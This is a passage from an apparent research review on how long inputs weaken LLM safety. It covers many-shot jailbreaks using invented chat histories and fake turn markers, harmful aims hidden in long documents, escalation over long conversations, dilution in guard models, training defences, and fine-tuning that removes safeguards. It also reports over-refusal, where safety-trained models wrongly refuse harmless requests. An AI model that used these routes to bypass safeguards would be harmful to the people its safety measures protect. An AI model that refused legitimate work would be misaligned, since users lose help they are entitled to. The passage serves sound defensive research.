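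A follow-up experiment varied the length of the text in 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of documents. The shorter versions kept the most relevant paragraphs. Two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe once 500 words of related text were present, but adding more made little difference. A safety test that uses only unrelated filler could miss most of this drop in safety in a model like GPT-4o.

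A model may also have to recognise an unstated harmful aim. Fu and colleagues tested the same 100 aims but required the model to infer them from information elsewhere in the input. Without added text, an average of 55 per cent of answers were safe, compared with 100 per cent when the aims were stated. The average for inferred aims fell to 43 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 42 per cent at 64,000. The table gives the results for the six open-weight models, with the inferred-aim scores averaged over the three kinds of inference in the test.

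| Share of safe answers | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no added text | Inferred aim, 16,000 tokens | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 100% | 75% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99% | 58% | 45% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 36% | 22% | 26% |
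| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |

For the whole group, the gap between stated and inferred aims was 45 percentage points before the researchers added any text. It widened to 53 points at 16,000 tokens and stayed there at 64,000, so most of the weakness has little to do with length. The two gpt-oss models were exceptions. On short inputs, they did nearly as well with inferred aims as with stated ones, but they gave about half as many safe answers at 64,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next became safer when the researchers added text.

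Closed models had the same weakness. At 64,000 tokens, the nine closed models averaged 39 per cent on inferred aims and the six open-weight models 46 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model, scored highest, with 78 per cent.

Fu and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-20b harmless aims to infer in the same way, and it worked out between 95 and 100 per cent of them at every length. The model was clearly able to make such inferences, though this doesn't prove that it understood each harmful aim before complying. If long inputs did make it hard for a model to put the information together, its answers would tend to be safer, since a model that never works out the aim can't fulfil it.

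Models answered more safely when they reasoned for longer. At 64,000 tokens, when gpt-oss-120b had to infer the harmful aim of a request, it answered safely 12 per cent of the time at its low reasoning setting, 40 per cent at medium and 63 per cent at high. Fu and colleagues also read the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. The model failed to recognise the harm in 73 per cent of its answers at the low setting and 13 per cent at high. In another 10 per cent at high, it gave a warning but still complied. An operator can therefore recover some of the lost safety by choosing a higher setting, but someone who doesn't want the safeguards can choose the low one.

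Harmful text in the input does not always make a model misbehave. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a few harmful examples on one subject change a model's answers to unrelated questions. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, presented either as earlier answers by an assistant or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 questions, most on other subjects. The rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as an assistant's answers, and stayed below 1 per cent when it appeared as documents.

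The result depended on whether the input presented the advice as behaviour to continue. Liu and colleagues found no such gap in several other leading models, including open-weight ones, which counts against treating the effect as a general property of language models. The experiment is weak evidence about input length, because its eight short examples are far fewer than the hundreds to which the power law for in-context learning applies. Liu and colleagues counted misaligned answers to harmless questions, not compliance with harmful requests, so a model could pass this test and still fail to recognise an unstated harmful aim.

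### Why refusal rates can mislead

A long input can damage both an agent's tendency to refuse and its ability to do the task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured both with AgentHarm, a test that gives models simulated tools and a mix of harmless tasks and harmful ones, such as fraud or disinformation. They padded the tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of text and used the easiest version, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that poor planning would not explain the failures. Of their four models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 was open-weight.

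When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5 per cent to about 40 per cent at 200,000 tokens. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell, but it is unclear by how much. Hadeliya and colleagues report a fall from about 80 to 10 per cent in their abstract, but only a halving in their results.

Both models also became worse at harmless tasks, so their refusal rates alone don't show whether they became more or less safe. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it could hardly carry out harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but its score on harmless tasks had halved from 80 to 40 per cent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its refusals. When they extended the padding to 800,000 tokens, its refusal rate came back down while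 its abilities continued to decline.

Refusal rates alone can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks and completes the other 20. With a very long input, it refuses only 10 and fails at the other 90, so it completes no harmful tasks despite refusing far fewer. But this safety depends on the model's incompetence. A later version that keeps its abilities over the same input but still refuses only 10 tasks could complete the other 90. A useful test therefore has to report refusals alongside the model's success at both harmful and harmless tasks.

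By this standard, DeepSeek-V3.1 deserves more attention than its steadier results suggest. Its score on harmless tasks fell by only 10 percentage points with random padding. Its score on harmful tasks rose slightly up to 50,000 tokens, perhaps because it refused a little less often. Near the limit of its 128,000-token window, it refused much more often, and its score on harmful tasks returned to about where it had started. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, so its results show little about whether padding weakens refusals.

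A small share of the refusals came after the agent had begun to work, when it might already have gathered information or called a tool. A count of refusals doesn't distinguish these from immediate refusals, even though some of the harm may already have happened.

The models' hosts may also have affected the results. Hadeliya and colleagues used OpenAI's own API for GPT-4.1-nano and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models on many hosts, for the other three. Any of these providers could have applied its own safety filter. If a filter blocked a request, the test may have recorded a refusal that the model never made. This matters less for a closed model, since customers always receive the filter with the model. But a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 comes without the host's filter, so a test run through a host may overstate its safety. Running the weights directly, without a filter,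 would show whether filters affected the results.

Safety training can also make a model refuse more legitimate requests. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1 with two versions that other researchers had trained further for safety. When the models had to infer the aim of a request, safe answers rose from 34 per cent in the original to 82 per cent in one version and 55 per cent in the other. But on a separate test of harmless prompts, wrongful refusals rose from 1.6 per cent to 41 and 36 per cent respectively. An operator would probably find either version hard to use, despite its better safety score.

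### Rules in long conversations

An operator can also give the model explicit safety instructions, which helped considerably in Lu and colleagues' tests. A short safety reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's long-input score from 13.4 to 60.2 per cent, and a stronger instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness raised it to 84.4 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 19.1 to 45.6 per cent with the reminder and 75.8 per cent with the stronger instruction. Both models still did better on short inputs. The scores count only safe answers to harmful requests, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the instructions would make the models refuse.

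The documents in those tests were a few thousand words long, and the model gave only one answer, but an agent may work for dozens of turns after reading its rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. On the second turn, the model read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every answer, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and software checked whether the report followed the rules.

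Mistral Large 3 obeyed an instruction not to use bullet points in 73 per cent of reports at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Nobody had told the model to ignore the ban on bullet points, and the longest sessions reached only about 35,000 tokens. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. An operator who checked only for the incident number would think that the model was still following all its instructions.

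The full results support a narrower conclusion. Compliance with some rules clearly falls over a session, but whether a rule is a prohibition or a requirement doesn't reliably predict which ones. Gamage has rule-by-rule data for only four of the 12 models, and one of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60 to 10 per cent, but Nemotron 120B's moved up and down without a steady decline. Most other prohibitions held up well. Even at turn 25, the models nearly always obeyed the bans on the word "however" and the first person, although Mistral used forbidden code blocks more often as the session went on. Qwen's compliance with a rule requiring a closing tag was only between 17 and 47 per cent.

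Gamage attributes the decay mainly to dilution, in which the policy file receives less attention as the conversation grows. In-context learning is another possible explanation. Each answer with an incident number gives the model an example to copy, but an answer without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned. Once the model uses bullet points, they become an example too. The experiment could not separate these effects.

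A further comparison makes simple dilution a less convincing explanation. In some sessions, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, and this usually led to more broken rules. For two models, other sessions used neutral descriptions of similar length instead. These accounted for 38 per cent of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. If the number of tokens were the main cause, the neutral descriptions should have led to a similar number of extra failures. However, neither model was among the four with rule-by-rule data.

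The position of an instruction also seems to matter. In Hadeliya and colleagues' agent tests, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost their abilities faster when the padding came after the task description, separating it from the point where the model had to act, than when the padding came before it. Lu and colleagues describe cases where a model complied with a harmful instruction placed before a long document but refused the same instruction placed after it. These are selected examples, but they suggest that distance can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests as well as its grasp of the task.

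Gamage proposes that operators repeat the rules before compliance with the bullet-point ban falls below half, which means at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. The precaution is sensible, but none of the sessions tested it. The seven-turn interval for Qwen also fits only the sessions without added tools. With the 20 cloud tools present, Qwen obeyed the ban in 10 per cent of reports by turn 5, so repeating the rules at turn 7 would be too late.

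Gamage also suggests ending a session before it reaches the same point, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. That would give up most of the benefit of a long context window. It may also be unnecessary for rules that matter more than formatting, since safety training might reinforce a ban on revealing passwords but not a ban on bullet points. The decay rate of one ban therefore can't be inferred from the other, and Gamage names a direct test of such security rules as the next step.

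### Guard models and dilution

A guard model can miss a harmful passage in a long input, even though it doesn't have to follow rules through a long conversation. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open-weight guard models, two of them in both a strict and a lenient mode, which gives 15 sets of results. They placed short harmful and harmless items from existing safety tests in Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest inputs would be about 44,000 tokens by the usual rule of thumb.

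Recall is the share of harmful items that a guard model flags. On average, it fell from 76 per cent at the shortest length to 25 per cent at the longest. The guards' treatment of harmless items hardly changed, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would not notice the fall in recall. The table shows five of the models.

| Harmful items flagged | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
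|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were almost equally good on short text, but at the greatest length WildGuard detected almost none of the harmful items, while gpt-oss-safeguard detected more than two thirds. Some failures were due to format, as the software could not read about 40 per cent of WildGuard's outputs at that length as verdicts. In a smaller test of six guards, recall also fell with length in other kinds of filler, by 41 percentage points in real chat transcripts, 35 in source code and 33 in Chinese text.

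Chen and colleagues separated the effect of dilution from that of length by repeating each harmful item until it filled an input of the same length, with no harmless filler. Average recall fell only from 85 to 68 per cent, compared with the fall from 76 to 25 per cent in Wikipedia text. Length alone therefore reduces recall somewhat, but most of the loss occurs because the harmful part makes up a smaller share of longer inputs.

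Measurements inside six of the guards are consistent with this. As the input grew 128-fold, each guard's attention to the harmful item at the moment of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The guard's internal score for "unsafe" also fell relative to its score for "safe". Attention spread evenly over all the words would have fallen far more, so the guards clearly do pick out harmful passages, but not strongly enough.

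An intervention by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. When they hid the filler in long inputs from the guards and left only the harmful item visible, recall rose from 48 to 70 per cent. Recall fell to 24 per cent when they left the same amount of random filler visible instead. Shortening the input alone did not help, so the guards needed to see the harmful item without the surrounding text.

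This is the clearest support so far for dilution as a cause of unsafe behaviour over long inputs. However, it comes from guard models, which return a verdict, and chat models, which either answer or refuse, may behave differently. Filler on the same subject as the harmful item improved the guards' recall by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, whereas related documents made the chat models tested by Lu and colleagues less safe. Related text may make a guard more likely to detect harm but a chat model more likely to carry out the harmful task.

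### Checking a long input in pieces

If dilution is the problem, an operator can reduce it by giving the guard less text at a time. Chunked detection splits a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and passes each one to the guard separately. A harmful paragraph that made up less than 1 per cent of the input may then fill half of one piece. If the guard flags any piece, the whole input counts as unsafe. The method needs no new training and works with any guard model, including one available only through an API.

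Chen and colleagues first ran the guard on the whole input. If it found nothing, they split the input into pieces, with the piece size chosen for the input's length, and checked each piece. This raised the average F1 score of six guards from 65 to 82 overall, and from 40 to 79 at 32,768 words. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. On the longest inputs, the guards processed about 2.9 times as many tokens as in a single check.

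Chunked detection also worked on long attacks from other research. Average recall rose from 74 to 100 per cent on inputs filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and from 65 to 81 per cent on harmful requests hidden in long harmless text. Neither set contained harmless inputs, so these tests could not measure false alarms. The benefit was large for Llama Guard 3 but close to zero for PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs fairly well without chunking.

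The main drawback is that every additional piece gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. The share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged rose from 17 to 29 per cent on the main test. With a fixed size of 256 words, it reached 45 per cent for the longest inputs, and with 64-word pieces it reached 75 per cent. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag an input of N pieces with probability

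1 − (1 − p)^N.

A million-token input would split into roughly 2,900 pieces of 256 words. Even if the guard wrongly flagged only one harmless piece in a thousand, it would flag about 95 per cent of harmless inputs of that length, so an operator could not simply block everything it flagged.

False-alarm rates on real documents may differ from the measured ones. Chen and colleagues removed every filler passage that any of several guard models flagged as unsafe, which would tend to lower the rates. But some of the harmless items came from tests that deliberately use suspicious-looking requests, which would raise the rates. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own documents before choosing a piece size.

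Chunked detection may also miss the unstated aims that Fu and colleagues studied, because a guard that reads each piece separately can't compare information from different parts of the input. A guard that reads the whole input could in principle connect that information, but at these lengths it often misses even an explicit harmful request. Chen and colleagues did not test their method on unstated aims.

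The researchers also tried changing the guard itself. A small number of attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms in each layer, were especially good at picking out harmful passages at every length. Making these heads concentrate more sharply raised the average F1 score from 65 to 76. This was a smaller gain than with chunked detection, but it came with fewer false alarms (22 per cent) and fewer tokens (at most 1.8 times the original number). The method requires access to the guard's internal calculations, so an operator can use it only with an open-weight guard.

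## Experiments on safety training for long inputs

Refusal training comes with the weights, whereas a host has to install a guard model and pay to run it. Meta and two groups of outside researchers have trained models on safe answers to long, risky inputs, and all three report safer behaviour. Only one of the three compared long examples with short versions of the same examples. The short versions produced about three fifths of the improvement, which suggests that the subject of the training examples matters at least as much as their length.

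### Meta's account of Llama 3

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and a context window of up to 128,000 tokens. A short passage on long-context safety in Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes training against inputs filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Meta added examples to its supervised fine-tuning data in which the input contains such behaviour but the final answer is safe. The passage does not include the number or length of these examples.

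Meta reports that this training greatly reduced the violation rate, the share of answers that break its safety policy, and "effectively" neutralised the effect of longer inputs, even those with 256 bad examples. That many examples would fill about a quarter of the window, based on Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate of their length. Meta also reports little or no effect on most measures of helpfulness or on false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request.

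Meta used two long-input tests. In one, the model received a long document containing information that someone could misuse, along with questions about it. In the other, it received an invented chat history full of unsafe exchanges, followed by an unrelated request. Meta compared the 405-billion-parameter Llama model with two unnamed competitors. Llama had fewer violations and fewer false refusals than one of them. It was much safer than the other but refused more harmless requests.

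Meta measured false refusals only on the document test, because the chat-history test had no harmless requests. A model that refused everything after a long run of bad exchanges would have got a perfect score on the chat-history test. The claim that the training caused few false refusals is therefore weakest for the inputs the training was meant to handle. Meta gives the long-input rates only in a chart. It acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce its safety figures, because the tests are internal.

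Outside tests of the smallest model gave less favourable results. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the released 8-billion-parameter version 48 bad examples, fewer than a fifth of the 256 that Meta mentions. The model then gave inappropriate answers to about 45 per cent of one set of harmful questions and 29 per cent of another. Meta's wording suggests that it trained all sizes in the same way, but its main safety results are for the largest. Meta also found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data to become as safe as its 70-billion-parameter models. Long-context training may well have protected the largest model much better than the smallest, which people can run on a single graphics processor.

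Meta's red team found another weakness in long conversations. A user could start with a fairly harmless request and ask for slightly more extreme material each time. Once a model had begun to produce harmful text, it often continued. Meta expected the problem to become more common as context windows grew. Training a model to ignore a run of bad examples might not help, because each request differs only slightly from one the model has just answered.

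Meta also found that safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages, so it had to collect examples in each one. Long inputs may likewise need their own examples, though Meta did not test this.

Meta published a guard model, Llama Guard 3, alongside the main models. When it checked both requests and answers in English, it reduced violations by 86 per cent but slightly more than doubled false refusals. If long-context training does leave false refusals unchanged, it reduces a model's usefulness to an operator less than a guard does.

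### A training set for three kinds of long input

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, published far more detail about their training. Their dataset has only its name in common with the benchmark by Lu and colleagues. It contains 17,000 samples with an average length of 40,900 tokens, and each one pairs a long input and a question with a safe answer. The samples cover three situations:

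- **Harmful query:** The documents are harmless, but the question is harmful or misleading. For instance, someone may claim a respectable profession to justify a dangerous request.
- **Partly harmful context:** The researchers inserted harmful statements into a long, otherwise harmless text.
- **Fully harmful context:** The whole input is harmful, such as a long series of bad exchanges. The test also uses crime novels.

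The training set has five tasks of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third, because long harmful texts are difficult to collect. The set covers safety in a broad sense. In one task, for example, the model answers medical exam questions that come with a chapter from a medical reference book, and the safe answer is the correct one.

The accompanying test, LongSafetyBench, has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions averaging 41,900 tokens. Typically, one option misunderstands the task, one misses the relevant information, one recognises the risk but is still unsafe, and one is safe. The main score is the share of questions on which the model gives the safe option the highest probability. A model that guessed among four options would score about 25 per cent.

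Huang and colleagues trained six open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They limited training inputs to 32,000 tokens, which is less than the average sample length, so the models can't have seen many of the samples whole. The table gives the safe-response scores before and after training. The last two pairs of columns show scores for the partly harmful contexts alone and for the full test with a limit of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

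| Safe responses (%) | All, before | All, after | Partly harmful, before | Partly harmful, after | 128,000 limit, before | 128,000 limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 50.6 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 66.5 | 60.7 | 66.3 | 49.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 | 42.8 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 37.3 | 45.5 |
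| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 | 47.2 | 48.8 | 50.3 | 40.4 | 46.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 49.2 | 56.7 |

Every model improved overall, and the average score rose from 44.9 to 52.6 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B gained the most, about 15 percentage points, followed by InternLM3 with 8. Even after training, the models on average failed to choose the safe option in nearly half of the cases.

A second score measures how often a model chose an option that recognised the harm, whether or not the option was safe. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rose from 63.0 to 72.4 per cent. When it recognised the harm, its share of safe choices hardly changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B recognised harm only somewhat more often, but when it did, its share of safe choices rose from 73 to 87 per cent. The same data thus seem to have mainly improved Llama's recognition of harm and the safety of Qwen's choices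 once it recognised harm.

### Whether the safety examples have to be long

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data combined with general long-context training can't replace long safety data. To test this, they made a short version of their dataset with the same questions and answers but without the long inputs. They also tried two widely used collections of short safety data, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. In every case, half of the training data was LongAlign, a set of ordinary long-input tasks.

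This comes close to isolating the effect of input length, which earlier studies did not do. The table also gives results on SALAD-Bench, which tests models on short requests, including disguised and manipulative ones. Higher scores mean safer responses on both tests.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, long inputs | Qwen2.5 7B, long inputs | Llama 3.1 8B, short attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
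| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| LongAlign and HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| LongAlign and BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LongAlign and the short version of LongSafety | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| LongAlign and the full LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

On long inputs, the full dataset raised Llama's score by 11.3 points and the short version raised it by 7.2, or 64 per cent as much. For Qwen, the figures were 12.2 and 7.6, or 62 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came without any long safety examples, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion is too strong.

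The researchers did not train a model on LongAlign alone, so general practice with long inputs could explain some of this improvement, but probably only a little. The runs with HH-RLHF and BeaverTails also included LongAlign, and they changed the long-input scores by between −0.6 and 3.2 points. Unless those two collections cancelled out a benefit from LongAlign, the short version did better because its questions resembled those in the test. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails probably did poorly more because of their content than their length.

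Adding the long inputs gave a further 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, chance alone would produce a gap of at least about 4.4 points one time in twenty. The comparison here is probably more precise because both versions of each model answered the same questions, and the results for the two models are similar. Still, repeating the training could give somewhat different scores.

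The results on short attacks are better evidence that long training examples help. Llama scored 13.8 after training with the short version and 33.7 with the full one, and the difference for Qwen was just as large. It is surprising that long training inputs helped so much with short requests. One possible reason is that a model trained on the long samples has to find a harmful request among other text, and a disguised request poses a similar problem. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

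A developer with a limited budget could start with short examples on the right subjects and then add some long ones. Training on a 40,000-token sample takes far more computation than training on its question alone, but the developer may not need many samples. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, improved quickly until about 400 training steps of eight samples each, then levelled off. By then they had trained on about 3,200 samples, less than a fifth of the dataset.

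*LLM Reinforcement in Context* (2025) argues, citing earlier work, that making alignment last over long inputs requires exponentially more training examples. The results from Huang and colleagues show no sign of this at tens of thousands of tokens, though a million tokens could be different.

### Where the training helped least

On average, the six models improved by 11.2 points on harmful queries and 11.6 on fully harmful contexts, but only 2.1 on partly harmful ones. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 52.5 to 43.5 per cent on partly harmful contexts, although Huang and colleagues state that all the models improved on every kind of input. The fully harmful contexts had only one training task and improved much more, so a shortage of training tasks doesn't explain the weak result on partly harmful ones.

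Partly harmful contexts are probably the most important of the three for an operator who loads web pages or other people's documents into a model. Dilution should also matter most for these inputs, as it did for the guard models Chen and colleagues tested. Training may teach a model what to do with a harmful passage without making it much better at finding one.

Half of the ten test tasks also appeared in the training data. Surprisingly, the models gained an average of only 1.3 points on these familiar tasks, compared with 11.9 on the unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues take the larger gain as a sign that the training generalises, but the models may instead have become more inclined to refuse. Refusing improves the score on several of the unfamiliar tasks, such as one where the safe option is to reject a question about how a criminal in a novel escaped the law. It wouldn't help with some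 of the familiar tasks, which include answering medical exam questions and listing the crimes mentioned in a text.

None of the tests that Huang and colleagues list measures false refusals. A test with harmless requests that look suspicious could have settled the question. Fu and colleagues found many false refusals in safety-trained reasoning models.

With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B gained only 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 at 32,000, while the other five models gained between 5.6 and 15.0. But these results provide less evidence about long inputs than the limits suggest, because the limits are maximum lengths and the questions average 41,900 tokens. Unless the researchers added text, most inputs must have been far shorter than 128,000 tokens, which would fit the nearly identical scores at 64,000 and 128,000.

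To fit longer inputs within the 32,000 limit, Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle, which could remove the passage a question was about. This may be why the original Llama 3.1 8B did better with the 128,000 limit (49.3 per cent) than with the 32,000 limit (43.2 per cent).

The multiple-choice format is a more basic weakness, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that chooses a safe answer from a list may still write an unsafe one of its own. The refusals they print as examples of improved behaviour are options the models chose, so they don't show what the models would write. The format may also have inflated the gains. After the safety training, Qwen2.5 7B's score on a multiple-choice test of easy science questions rose from 60.0 to 71.8 per cent. Safety samples are unlikely to have taught it that much science, so it may partly have become better at answering multiple-choice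 questions in general.

The training did little obvious damage to the models' other abilities, though the figures aren't entirely consistent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one table lists the original Qwen2.5 7B at 73.2 per cent and another at 75.2. The trained versions scored between 72.7 and 73.2, so Qwen's score fell by at most 0.5 points or by 2 to 2.5 points, depending on which baseline is right.

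### Refusing after many bad examples

A model trained to ignore bad examples in its input might also become worse at learning from good ones. For example, a company that shows a model twenty correctly completed forms needs it to follow the pattern on the next one. Ackerman and Panickssery looked for this side effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and added a measure in the serving layer.

In that measure, input cleaning, the host strips user input of the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. An invented conversation then no longer has the format of the assistant's own earlier answers. An attacker can still make up other markers, so the researchers tested the model on those too.

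The researchers used about 4,000 training examples. Some contained a long run of bad behaviour (either answering harmful questions or insulting the user), with real or invented markers, followed by a proper final answer. Others were normal conversations, and a few were number patterns for the model to continue, included to preserve in-context learning.

The next table gives the share of answers that two AI judges considered appropriate after many bad examples, averaged across the two. The inputs contained 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions. Training included examples from the first set and the insults, but none from the other two sets.

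| Appropriate answers | Original model | Original model, cleaned input | Further-trained model | Further-trained model, cleaned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 55.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 78.5% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

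Input cleaning alone was enough for all three sets of harmful questions, but it did much less to stop the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a small model does not understand the invented markers. If so, cleaning might protect a more capable model less. Further training worked on both the harmful questions and the insults, including questions the training had not covered.

The model showed no loss of in-context learning on a task where it had to work out from examples alone whether to write "even" or "odd" for each digit. This is reassuring, but it is one simple task, and the training had included pattern tasks to preserve this ability. The further-trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which could easily be chance.

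In long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers in 52 to 59 per cent of side-by-side comparisons and the further-trained model's in 18 to 23 per cent. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the further-trained model explained less and used fewer lists. However, the judges liked its refusals better, and when they saw one answer at a time, they considered both versions equally appropriate. The researchers think a wider range of ordinary conversations in the training data might restore the original style.

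They also abandoned some other methods. Adding signals to the model's internal values either had too little effect or disrupted its normal work. Training the model to predict the bad answers as well as the final refusal made it much more resistant, but they considered this too dangerous because the model might be learning the bad behaviour.

The experiment covered only fairly short inputs, and one of its projections suggests that the protection would fail on longer ones. On the first set of harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery expected the further-trained model to start giving harmful answers again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They described this as four times the model's context window, which they put at 8,192 tokens. But Meta gives Llama 3.1 a window of up to 128,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model with that limit, so the projected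 failure falls well within the window.

On the other three sets, the further-trained model did not become more likely to give a bad answer as the number of examples grew, but results with 48 examples don't show whether that would hold for thousands.

### What developers disclose

Llama 3.1's window is an eighth as long as those of several newer open-weight models. An operator choosing among these models would want to know how reliably each one refuses harmful requests at different input lengths. Developers publish figures on long inputs, but many of these don't measure refusals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, compares the larger V4 model with closed competitors on finding information in a long input. The model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its results were very stable up to 128,000 tokens. This ability could help a model recognise a harmful sentence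 in a long document, but it could also help the model carry out a harmful instruction.

Tests of long tasks have the same limitation. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes an internal set of software-engineering tests that includes multi-step tasks. A model that can stay on task for longer is more useful to an operator, and also to someone with a harmful aim if its refusals fail.

Developers can train models on very long inputs. In an overview of its K3 report, Moonshot AI mentions reinforcement learning with contexts of a million tokens, about thirty times the limit that Huang and colleagues used. The areas it lists for large-scale task creation are general reasoning, general agent work and coding. The same equipment could presumably train a model to refuse at those lengths.

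According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot took a different precaution with its next model by cutting hacking data before it released the weights in October 2026. A longer input does not give a model a skill it lacks, unless the input supplies the missing knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the models' scores on many ability tests at the low, medium and high reasoning settings, a format that would also suit safety over long inputs. On a test of customer-service tasks for a shop, for example, the larger model scored 49.4, 62.0 and 67.8 per cent. Its safety scores in Fu and colleagues' test also rose with the reasoning setting, so an operator who chooses the low setting to save money loses some ability and some safety. A similar table of harmful answers and false refusals for inputs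 of 1,000, 100,000 and a million tokens would show operators where they need extra safeguards.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every training stage, saved version and piece of data for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, designed partly for long-context reasoning. Outsiders can therefore measure how long Olmo's safety examples are, which they can't do for Llama. They could also take a version saved before safety training and run the clean test of input length on it, including the run on ordinary long inputs alone that Huang and colleagues left out.

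## Experiments on safeguards after the weights are changed

Anyone with a copy of the weights can try to train away a safeguard, including long-context safety training. Researchers test safeguards by fine-tuning released models and measuring how much of the protection remains. Ordinary refusal training does badly in these tests, as do most defences designed to resist tampering, and some of these defences also damage the model.

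### Scoring safety and ability together

As in the tests on long inputs, a safety score means little without a measure of ability, because a model that answers every question with gibberish would get a perfect safety score.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply the two measures. Their score after t steps of fine-tuning is

score(t) = safety(t) × ability(t).

Safety here means the share of questions the model gets wrong on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Ability means its average accuracy on three general tests.

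Suppose a model starts with a safety of 0.9 and an ability of 0.8, which multiply to a score of 0.72. After tampering, its safety is 0.2 and its ability is 0.78, so the score falls to 0.156. The model has lost most of its safety but kept nearly all of its ability. Another model might end with a safety of 0.95 and an ability of 0.1. Its score is lower, at 0.095, but it is useless rather than dangerous, so it helps to see safety and ability separately as well as their product.

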